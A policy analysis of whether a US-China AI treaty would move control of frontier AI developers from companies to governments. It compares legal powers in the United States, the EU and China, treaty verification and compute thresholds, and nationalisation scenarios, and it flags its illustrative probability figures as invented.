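| Control right | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Owning the developer | 0 for most investors; 2 for foreign takeovers | 0 for most investors; 2 where member states screen foreign takeovers |
| Holding weights and chips | 0 at home; 2 for exports of the most advanced chips | 1: developers must protect the weights and account for how they do it |
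| Deciding what is trained | 0 | 1 above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Deciding what is released | 0 in federal law; 1 in California; 2 in practice for Fable 5 | 2, but only for the EU market and usually after release |
| Knowing what is done | 1 in California; voluntary federal access | Up to 3, since the Commission can examine models itself |

China would score higher than the United States or the EU on most of these rights. Neither the United States nor the EU has custody of a private developer's weights or chips, or control over its training decisions.

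### Whether a treaty would add much

States arguably already hold so much power that a treaty would make little difference. The US government cut a leading developer off from federal business and restricted a model that was ready for public release, both without a law on frontier AI. The European Commission can order a model withdrawn from a market of about 450 million people. A treaty that only required governments to test models and block dangerous releases would add little to the EU's existing powers, though it would give American practice a firmer legal basis.

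That conclusion does not hold for training. No American or European authority can refuse permission for a large training run, and an effective cap would require an authority with that power. Such a cap would move training decisions from level 0 to level 2 in the United States and from level 1 to level 2 in the EU.

Others argue that present control is too improvised to count as a baseline, and much of the American record supports them. One president created a reporting duty and the next revoked it. The government's time with new models shrank from 90 days to 30 between two drafts, and two courts reached opposite results on similar designations of the same company. EU powers are more stable, because changing the Act requires the agreement of the European Parliament and most member governments, but nobody knows how firmly the Commission will use them against American companies.

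A treaty and the domestic laws implementing it could specify who may stop a model and on what grounds. This would not always increase the state's power over a developer. Improvised state power has no clear limits, as Anthropic found when Hegseth tried to cut it off from every defence contractor. A law that let a regulator refuse a training run for stated reasons, subject to appeal, would place the company higher on the control scale but might still protect it better. The scale measures only how far a public body can go, not whether the company can predict or contest its decisions.

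Treaties are not permanent either. Trump took the United States out of a missile treaty with Russia in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, both times without a vote in Congress. The domestic laws implementing an AI treaty would be harder to undo, since only Congress could repeal them.

Those laws would first have to pass. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and any limits on American companies would have to pass both houses, so a Congress that rejects Amodei's outline because it dislikes regulation would probably reject an AI treaty too. But some members may oppose domestic limits mainly because they fear that China would keep developing AI while American companies stopped. A treaty that bound China could win them over, and the treaty would then have caused the shift in control.

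## Unequal effects on Chinese and American developers

If the United States and China signed the same AI treaty, American developers would face controls that are new to them, while Chinese developers already answer to officials on many matters. But this difference is smaller for controls on training, because China's published rules mostly cover what companies offer to the public.

### How Chinese officials steer private companies

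The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which seven Chinese agencies issued in 2023. Article 17 covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most chatbots. Companies offering these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This is formally notification, level 1 on the control scale, but companies generally wait for the CAC to accept the filing before they launch, so it works much like a licence. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

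A 2024 technical standard sets out the assessment and lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that threatens the state. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must acceptably answer at least 90% of a sample of 1,000. The standard mostly covers what a model tells the public, with much less on whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

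Article 2 exempts models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer therefore needs no permission under these rules to carry out a large training run or to use the finished model internally.

Officials have other tools. In July 2021 the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after Didi listed its shares in New York against the regulator's wishes. App stores removed Didi's apps, and a year later the CAC fined the company about $1.2 billion. Chinese company law requires firms to support the activities of Communist Party branches among their staff. State-linked funds have bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat.

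Much of the steering works through computing power and money. The Cairo Review reports that the agency overseeing China's central state-owned companies has pushed them to invest in data centres. The country's latest five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services and a national system to monitor and allocate them. If a private developer trained its model on a state-owned cluster, it would own the model, but the chips would already be at level 3 without any treaty, because a public body would hold them.

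On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). Such standards could cover training, which the 2023 rules do not cover. But the announcement is not yet law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

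### Are Chinese developers already state-run?

Ownership records do not support the assumption, common among Americans, that the Chinese state owns the country's leading AI developers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled about 84% of it in early 2025. Venture capitalists and technology companies financed Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba reported a stake of about 36% in 2024. Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong and has shareholders around the world. Zhipu has closer ties to the state because investment funds belonging to several Chinese cities bought shares before it went public in January 2026, but the state's stake fell well short of control.

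Private ownership is weak evidence of a firm's independence from the state. In November 2020 Chinese regulators stopped Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group, from selling about $34 billion of shares, days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. The following April they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for abusing its market power, and Alibaba accepted the fine without going to court. American technology companies of that size would probably not give in so quickly, as Anthropic's lawsuits against the Department of War suggest.

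China's AI firms and its security officials disagree about buying American chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's essay collection *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that China's top AI firms want the chips for work that domestic ones cannot yet do well. Security officials worry that buying them would deepen China's dependence on American technology. According to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, Washington had issued some licences by late May, but no H200s had reportedly reached China because the Communist Party had restricted purchases.

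Officials overruled the companies, which suggests that the companies have interests of their own and are not simply arms of the state. It also puts purchases of advanced foreign chips at level 2 in practice. Orders still seem to be scarce. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 and attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips.

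Official pressure also has technical limits. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training failed repeatedly, and the company went back to Nvidia chips.

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has good reason to avoid outright takeovers, because frontier work depends on a small number of researchers who want freedom to experiment, good pay and contact with colleagues abroad. These researchers could leave if a ministry took over their company. Chinese policy documents therefore stress pay, access to computing power and movement between companies and research institutes.

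DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have also published the weights of many of their best models. After release, the Chinese government cannot recall the copies. Open release serves one of the state's interests by spreading Chinese technology abroad, so it is compatible with state steering, but it is hard to reconcile with state custody of the weights.

The evidence on military work is disputed. The Cairo Review finds no sign that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American agencies already use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. CSIS notes that Beijing has supported firms that develop AI with defence uses, and that Chinese-linked firms have reportedly used AI to sell information about US troop movements. Those reports concern what firms do with AI, not who directs the frontier developers.

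On balance, the leading Chinese developers are private companies that choose most of their own research but obey clear orders from officials. The Cairo Review predicts tougher measures if a lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, if a model caused a major security or political incident, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Even then, tighter licensing and compulsory government access would, it predicts, come before any formal seizure.

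### One clause in two legal systems

Suppose the two governments agreed on this clause: "No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP shall begin in the territory of a party, or under the direction of one of its companies, until a national authority has approved it in writing. Inspectors from the other party may visit the data centre to check." The words "under the direction of one of its companies" matter because Chinese companies also rent chips abroad.

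In the United States, Congress would have to create the permit, since no agency can refuse a training run today. The law would need to state the grounds for refusal and define a run so that a company could not divide one into several smaller ones. Vague wording would be open to legal challenge. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authorisation for decisions of great economic importance.

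Congress would also have to choose an agency, perhaps the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write detailed regulations. The agency would normally ask for public comments first, although the law allows it to skip this step for rules involving foreign affairs.

An American developer that could not get a permit could sue, and a judge could overturn a refusal that was arbitrary or ignored the evidence. The developer might also argue that compulsory approval amounts to censorship. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers computer source code. The censorship claim would still be uncertain, because model weights are not source code and a training run is even less like a published text.

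Compensation for a refusal is unlikely. Courts usually apply a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), weighing the owner's loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A company that had spent $3.1 billion on 100,000 chips could still use them to serve customers, which would weaken its case. It would have a better claim if foreign inspectors leaked its secrets. The American law that implements the chemical weapons treaty already lets companies sue the US government when inspectors' actions take their property, and an AI law could include the same right.

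In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would probably ratify the treaty. Creating the permit would take less work. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a ministry cannot create a new permit, but the State Council can do so by decision when it considers this necessary. A law or formal regulation should follow unless the permit is temporary. The CAC or the planning agency could then handle applications with its existing staff.

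Chinese officials might skip even that step and privately tell the few companies able to train such a model to ask permission first. The companies would probably comply. But the United States would have no published rule to examine, and the officials could withdraw the instruction just as privately.

Chinese companies can sue government agencies, but the courts do not hear challenges to State Council regulations or to "acts of state" in defence and foreign affairs. The Data Security Law of 2021 makes national security review decisions final. The licensing law provides for compensation when an agency withdraws a valid licence in the public interest, but this would not help a company that had never received a licence.

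| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for the permit | Act of Congress, then agency regulations | State Council decision or regulation |
| Who would issue it | A new agency, or an old one with new powers | An existing regulator |
| Challenge to a refusal | A federal court could overturn it | Possible in principle, but courts cannot review some decisions |
| Compensation for a refusal | Unlikely | Unlikely |
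| When rules for the chemical treaty were ready | Law in October 1998, regulations in December 1999 | Regulation in December 1995 |

The last row directly compares the two systems. The chemical treaty came into force in April 1997 with both countries as members. China's State Council had issued its regulation 16 months earlier. Congress passed its law 18 months late, and inspectors did not visit ordinary American chemical companies until 2000. An AI treaty could produce a similar gap, during which Chinese developers would need permits and American ones would not. However, the early date does not show how well Chinese officials enforced the regulation.

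### How far control would move

The clause would formally move training decisions from level 0 to level 2 in both countries. The practical change would be greater in the United States, because a Chinese official can probably already stop a training run with a phone call.

The threshold would also affect the two industries differently. A common estimate of a training run's size is six operations for each active parameter (a number in the model that takes part in a given calculation) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model:

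6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Moonshot's figures. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released the same month, took about 5 × 10²⁶. The clause would have required xAI to get a permit, but DeepSeek and Moonshot could each have done a training run about 30 times larger without one. Newer Chinese models probably used more compute. MIRI's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would have blocked all three companies' models.

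### Whether anyone would notice cheating

A private American company would find it hard to hide a forbidden training run for long. Journalists cover the leading developers closely, and those with public shareholders must disclose large investments. Employees move between rival companies and talk. An American whistleblower also risks much less than a Chinese one, who could face charges under state secrets laws.

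If fear of prison cut each insider's yearly chance of revealing a violation from the 1% assumed earlier to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 200 would talk would fall from 87% to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the United States would want more inspectors in China than China would want in the United States, which is more open.

Beijing could object that American openness mostly exposes companies rather than the government. The US government has kept large classified programmes from the public for years, and could hide a forbidden training run in one. Chinese developers are also more open than American ones about some of their lawful work. DeepSeek and Moonshot published the figures used above, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the size of their training runs.

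Published figures would not settle a dispute, because the company chooses them. Outsiders can count the parameters in a downloaded model but cannot tell how much data its developer used.

### Who would lose money

American developers sell access to the world's best models, so a cap on training would threaten the advantage their customers pay for. CSIS measures the American lead in months. If American developers had to stop at 10²⁶ FLOP, Chinese developers could keep increasing the size of their training runs until they reached the same limit. That would take about two and a half years if their training compute grew fourfold each year from the level used for DeepSeek-V3. Both American and Chinese companies could still improve their algorithms in the meantime.

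A ban on publishing weights would reverse the effect. It would barely affect Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep the weights of their best models private. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba would lose their main way of attracting users abroad. The Cairo Review notes that some foreign customers may prefer open Chinese models because the US government cannot restrict access to them, as it did with Fable 5.

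The terms on chips could matter more than either limit. Under Belfield's plan, countries that complied with an international agency could import advanced chips. This would help Chinese developers a great deal if their government let them buy the chips. American developers already have priority access to those chips, so they would gain nothing and face more competition for them.

### Why China might lose more

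The clause would shift control from companies to their own governments, but the right of inspection would also take some control from those governments. The US government would gain the power to approve training runs and would accept Chinese inspectors in return. China's government already has most of that power in practice, so it would gain little new authority at home in return for accepting American inspectors.

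Those inspectors might also see more than a developer's work. State-owned data centres in China rent computing power to many customers, which could include ministries or the armed forces. Chinese officials would have to let Americans in, hide the sensitive work, or move it to a site outside the treaty. American cloud companies that serve the Pentagon would have a similar problem, but the US government could more easily keep classified work in separate buildings, as it often does now.

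Chinese companies could lose along with the Chinese state. If officials wanted to keep foreigners out of the most important sites, they might close those sites to private developers as well. But a published permit system with fixed grounds for refusal would give Chinese companies more certainty than informal instructions do, provided officials followed it.

This argument has force, but China has admitted foreign inspectors to its chemical plants since the 1990s. A chemical plant reveals much less about a country's military plans than a data centre might, so the precedent shows that Beijing will accept moderately revealing inspections, but not whether it would accept more revealing ones.

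### How far the two governments have come

Presidents Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. After their May meeting in Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Washington had not issued a similar statement by the time CSIS published its analysis.

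Their September meeting in Washington produced more definite results, with both governments announcing a channel for handling AI incidents and a formal dialogue that would meet in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Asked about this in Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson said that China respected the American wording, but went on using the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

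The American and Chinese governments have not announced who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

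The channel also depends on what each government knows. Chinese regulators can order a company to explain what happened, while American officials rely mainly on voluntary reports and Californian law. Washington could therefore fail to warn Beijing of an incident because no company had told it. Requiring developers to report serious incidents would fix this and move them only to level 1.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At the meeting on 19 November, he again opposed global regulation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects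 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. The understanding covers military use of models and does not limit how companies train or release them.

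As reported, none of these agreements binds a developer, so control rights in both countries are unchanged. The two largest AI powers can therefore agree on something without taking control from companies, though only because they have asked for so little.

The US government's strongest action that month was unilateral. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Such a data centre now needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it supplies Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that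 their disputes over AI chips and export controls remain open.

The rule could hurt a private Chinese developer more than anything the two presidents have agreed. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). The US government would then have slowed a Chinese company's training without a treaty or inspections, and without promising anything in return.

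However, the rule may have made a future treaty harder to verify. When a Chinese company trains in Malaysia, an American supplier can count the chips there, and the building's owner can see how many the company rents. If the company moves its work to Huawei chips in China, the United States will know much less about it. The rule also lets Washington offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for inspections.

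The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend (Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026)). Tariffs are likely to take up much of their time, because the trade truce they extended in September is about to run out.

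## Scenarios of government takeover with and without a treaty

No treaty limits frontier AI yet, so we can't observe whether one would lead governments to take over AI developers. On the political reading of the argument, a treaty probably would, even if the law allowed other methods and inspectors could work in private data centres. The evidence consists of forecasts, imagined histories and role-playing games, which show only what informed people find plausible.

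Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked another group how likely it was that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher odds, although two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

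War games have a similar weakness, because the designers write the rules and the players risk nothing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and technology companies. Races between the players were destabilising, cooperation helped to avert catastrophe, and companies' interests were hard to reconcile with governments'. These impressions are useful, but we cannot use them to estimate how often a real government would seize a developer.

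### How a treaty could lead to a takeover

A government that promised to cap training would need an office to register chips and approve large runs. It would also need secrecy rules, because foreign inspectors would visit sensitive buildings. If a shipment of chips then went missing, ministers might require security clearances for researchers and approved sites for model weights. After another scare, officials might insist on approving changes to training plans, and later propose changes themselves. No single step would be a takeover, but by the end officials would be directing training, which is level 3 on the control scale.

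Officials would have little reason to loosen control, since they would be blamed if they relaxed a rule shortly before a disaster. But agencies do not always grow. The chemical weapons inspectorate visits fewer factories than it did before the pandemic, and the US Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly while international controls were expanding. An AI agency might find it easier than the chemical weapons inspectorate to argue for more power, because AI models, unlike nerve gas, improve every year.

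### How rivalry could lead to one

Without a treaty, the United States and China may each worry that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) shows how this fear can support a national project. It treats Chinese infrastructure plans worth about $250 billion as a possible first step towards a nationally coordinated superintelligence strategy, and concludes that the race has already begun. Chinese officials could draw the same conclusion from American spending.

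The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. American analysts often conclude something similar about Beijing and its developers.

An agreement could relieve some of this pressure. The essay supports a suggestion by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, that the United States lead a global governance body that might include China. The two governments could then discuss dangerous models and crises before their security officials decided that only unilateral control was safe. According to the essay, however, this would not solve the nationalisation problem.

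Researchers who study soft nationalisation expect rivalry to increase state control in small steps. They consider a full takeover unlikely because it would be expensive, face fierce legal resistance and put the American lead in AI at risk. In one of their scenarios, set in 2029, US intelligence agencies learn that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones. The government responds by requiring security clearances and chip permits, taking seats on developers' boards, and making developers devote substantial resources to military AI. This last requirement would in effect give the government control over some of the developers' training decisions, without a treaty or a change of ownership.

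Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that Western AGI development need not end up in a single project. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but two can survive if the market is worth more than twice the cost of training. In a hypothetical case where AGI earned $250 billion and cost each developer $100 billion to train, two developers splitting the revenue equally would each make a profit of $25 billion. The government could meet its security needs through contracts with both.

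Merging American AI projects might not help the US against China either. Pooling chips could extend the American lead, but China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. If a government takeover of AI projects in one country makes a takeover in the other more likely, an agreement that prevented the first might prevent both.

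### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. One chapter, *IV. The Project*, predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. It argues that the AI race will draw in the national security state and that no start-up can handle superintelligence. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about fast progress and military importance but denies that a government takeover follows from them, because armed forces also depend on private companies for aircraft and satellites.

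The prediction's deadline has not passed. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that by 21 May 2026 the leading developers had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* also leaves the prediction open, noting that national-security involvement is growing. Since then, the White House has arranged voluntary early access to new models and restricted one of them, but it has not taken over frontier training.

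The forecast is hard to score because "some form of" project is vague. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. It might count on a generous reading, but private developers still decide what frontier models to train.

### AI 2027

The best-known takeover scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists each in AI governance and technical work. Because the exercises helped shape the story, they can't serve as an independent test of it. The story has two endings, and the table follows the one in which the leading American developer, the fictional OpenBrain, slows down.

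| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise AI research, merging its best researchers into one group over the following year |
| February 2027 | The US president considers nationalising OpenBrain and decides against it |
| October 2027 | Government officials join a committee that oversees OpenBrain |
| November 2027 | The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five rivals' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain |
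| December 2027 | The United States and China discuss a deal but do nothing |
| July 2028 | The two countries agree to a treaty |

The American takeover comes eight months before the treaty and helps bring about the negotiations. It raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, and China, fearing it will never catch up, asks for a mutual slowdown. Both the treaty and state control are in place at the end of 2028, but the treaty did not cause the control.

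The November takeover relies on a broad reading of the law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites the president's power under the Defense Production Act to control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. A government project might use this power to monopolise computing power, which would prevent private frontier training without nationalising any company. The power applies more clearly to new chips than to chips already in a company's data centre, because the Act no longer lets the president requisition property.

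The scenario's first prediction about state control has not come true. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are still separate companies, and Beijing steers them but has not merged their researchers. The scenario also has the Pentagon quietly expanding its work with the leading American developer in late 2026, whereas the Pentagon actually spent much of the year trying to cut Anthropic off. The American takeover comes in late 2027 in the scenario. A delay would not refute the predicted order of events, since Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI but thought it could well take longer.

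### A scenario with an early treaty

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal before either government takes over its developers. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander, who contributed to both scenarios, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that American leaders make only good decisions in the story, while other countries follow their own interests.

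The two governments find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, which auditors from the other country can inspect. Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models there, under a capability limit that both governments raise at the same rate. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about the plan, each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator. Axios' *First look* (2026) likewise describes a slowdown involving several companies in several countries.

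Plan A would put training decisions at level 2, knowledge at level 3, and chips at level 2 or higher. An order to move the chips would come close to custody. The companies would remain private, so the scenario is a detailed example of a strict treaty without full absorption. It cannot show that real politicians would stop there, because their good judgement is a premise of the story.

One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, doubts that leaders would leave superintelligence in private hands if they believed it was dangerous enough to justify a deal with China. Without that belief, the reader argues, they would have no reason to make the deal. The reader adds that a government takeover would make a simple campaign promise at a time when voters distrust AI companies.

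Government takeover is a serious possibility, but governments have let private companies operate dangerous technology under strict supervision, as Japan does with nuclear power. Leaders might also want a treaty because they think nobody, including their own officials, should build superintelligence yet. Taking over a developer would be less useful to them if a treaty barred the developer from building it.

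*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds a different gap in Plan A, which explains in detail how governments would see what companies' chips were doing but has almost nothing on the procedures governments would have to follow when they permit or forbid a particular use. The growth of agencies would be hardest to stop there. A reply in the same discussion contends that surveillance would be worse in most futures without the deal, partly because the public would see much less of how companies train AI and how governments regulate it.

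Others called the chip controls a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds that governments have long regulated ordinary products such as eggs and milk without becoming dictatorships. The comparison works better for registering chip factories than for deciding how capable a model may be, because that decision affects what millions of people can do with the chips.

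### What might trigger a takeover

The Cairo Review lists four events that could push Washington to run parts of developers' work, or even to a takeover, and five that could lead Beijing to take harder measures. The last column gives this report's own judgement of how a verified cap on training would affect each event.

| Country | Trigger | Probable effect of a verified cap |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A model crosses a recognised threshold in hacking, biology, automated research or strategic planning | Less likely while the cap holds |
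| United States | Regulators learn of a major training run or jump in ability too late, or cannot evaluate it | Less likely |
| United States | The armed forces come to depend on frontier models | Little change |
| United States | A shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough | Less likely, but discovering a violation would also be a shock |
| China | An indispensable developer resists state guidance | Little change |
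| China | A model causes a major safety or political incident | Somewhat less likely |
| China | War, a crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten access to chips | Less likely if the deal eases chip restrictions |
| China | American or allied developers cross a dangerous threshold while China relies on private firms whose incentives differ from the state's | Less likely while the cap holds |
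| China | Developers use foreign data centres or capital in ways Beijing finds unacceptable | Unclear: a chip registry would help, but foreign inspectors could cause alarm |

A working treaty would therefore give governments fewer reasons to take over developers. It would also make a takeover easier, because officials would have a registry of where the large clusters were and inspectors inside the buildings. If the treaty collapsed, the old fears would return, and governments would still have the registry and the inspectors.

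Some of the pressure for nationalisation has little to do with foreign rivals. R Street finds proposals for it among progressives, conservative populists and AI companies themselves, as well as security hawks. A treaty would not address many of their reasons, such as sharing AI's profits.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that states have a 60% chance of taking custody of frontier AI without a treaty and an 80% chance with one. The treaty would then raise the chance by 20 percentage points, but it would not necessarily shift control to states, because they would not take custody in one in five cases with a treaty.

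A simple model shows what could reverse the result. Let *r* be the chance that rivalry leads to custody and *g* the chance that growing agencies do. If the two are independent:

chance of custody = 1 − (1 − *r*) × (1 − *g*)

| Invented case | *r* | *g* | Chance of custody | Change from no treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 60% | 0% | 60% | – |
| Treaty that does not reduce rivalry | 60% | 50% | 80% | +20 points |
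| Treaty that reduces rivalry | 20% | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| Treaty that reduces rivalry and gives agencies narrow powers | 20% | 25% | 40% | −20 points |

Reliable verification would lower *r*, while fixed grounds for refusing a permit, a right of appeal and an end date for domestic laws would lower *g*. A treaty that nobody could verify might be the worst for companies, because it would add agencies without reassuring either government. A treaty that created an exclusive joint lab would bring custody by design, even if both governments felt secure.

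The chance of custody without a treaty also matters. If it were only 10%, even a treaty that ended the rivalry completely could do little to reduce it. With *g* at 25%, the chance of custody would instead rise to 25%.

Leaders' fear of AI, rather than the treaty, might also explain the whole of the original 20-point difference. Suppose the chance of custody is 80% where leaders are badly frightened of AI and 40% elsewhere, whether or not they have signed a treaty. If only frightened leaders sign treaties, the chance of custody will be 80% with a treaty. If half the leaders who do not sign are just as frightened, it will be 60% without one. These are the same figures as before, even though the treaty has no effect in this example.
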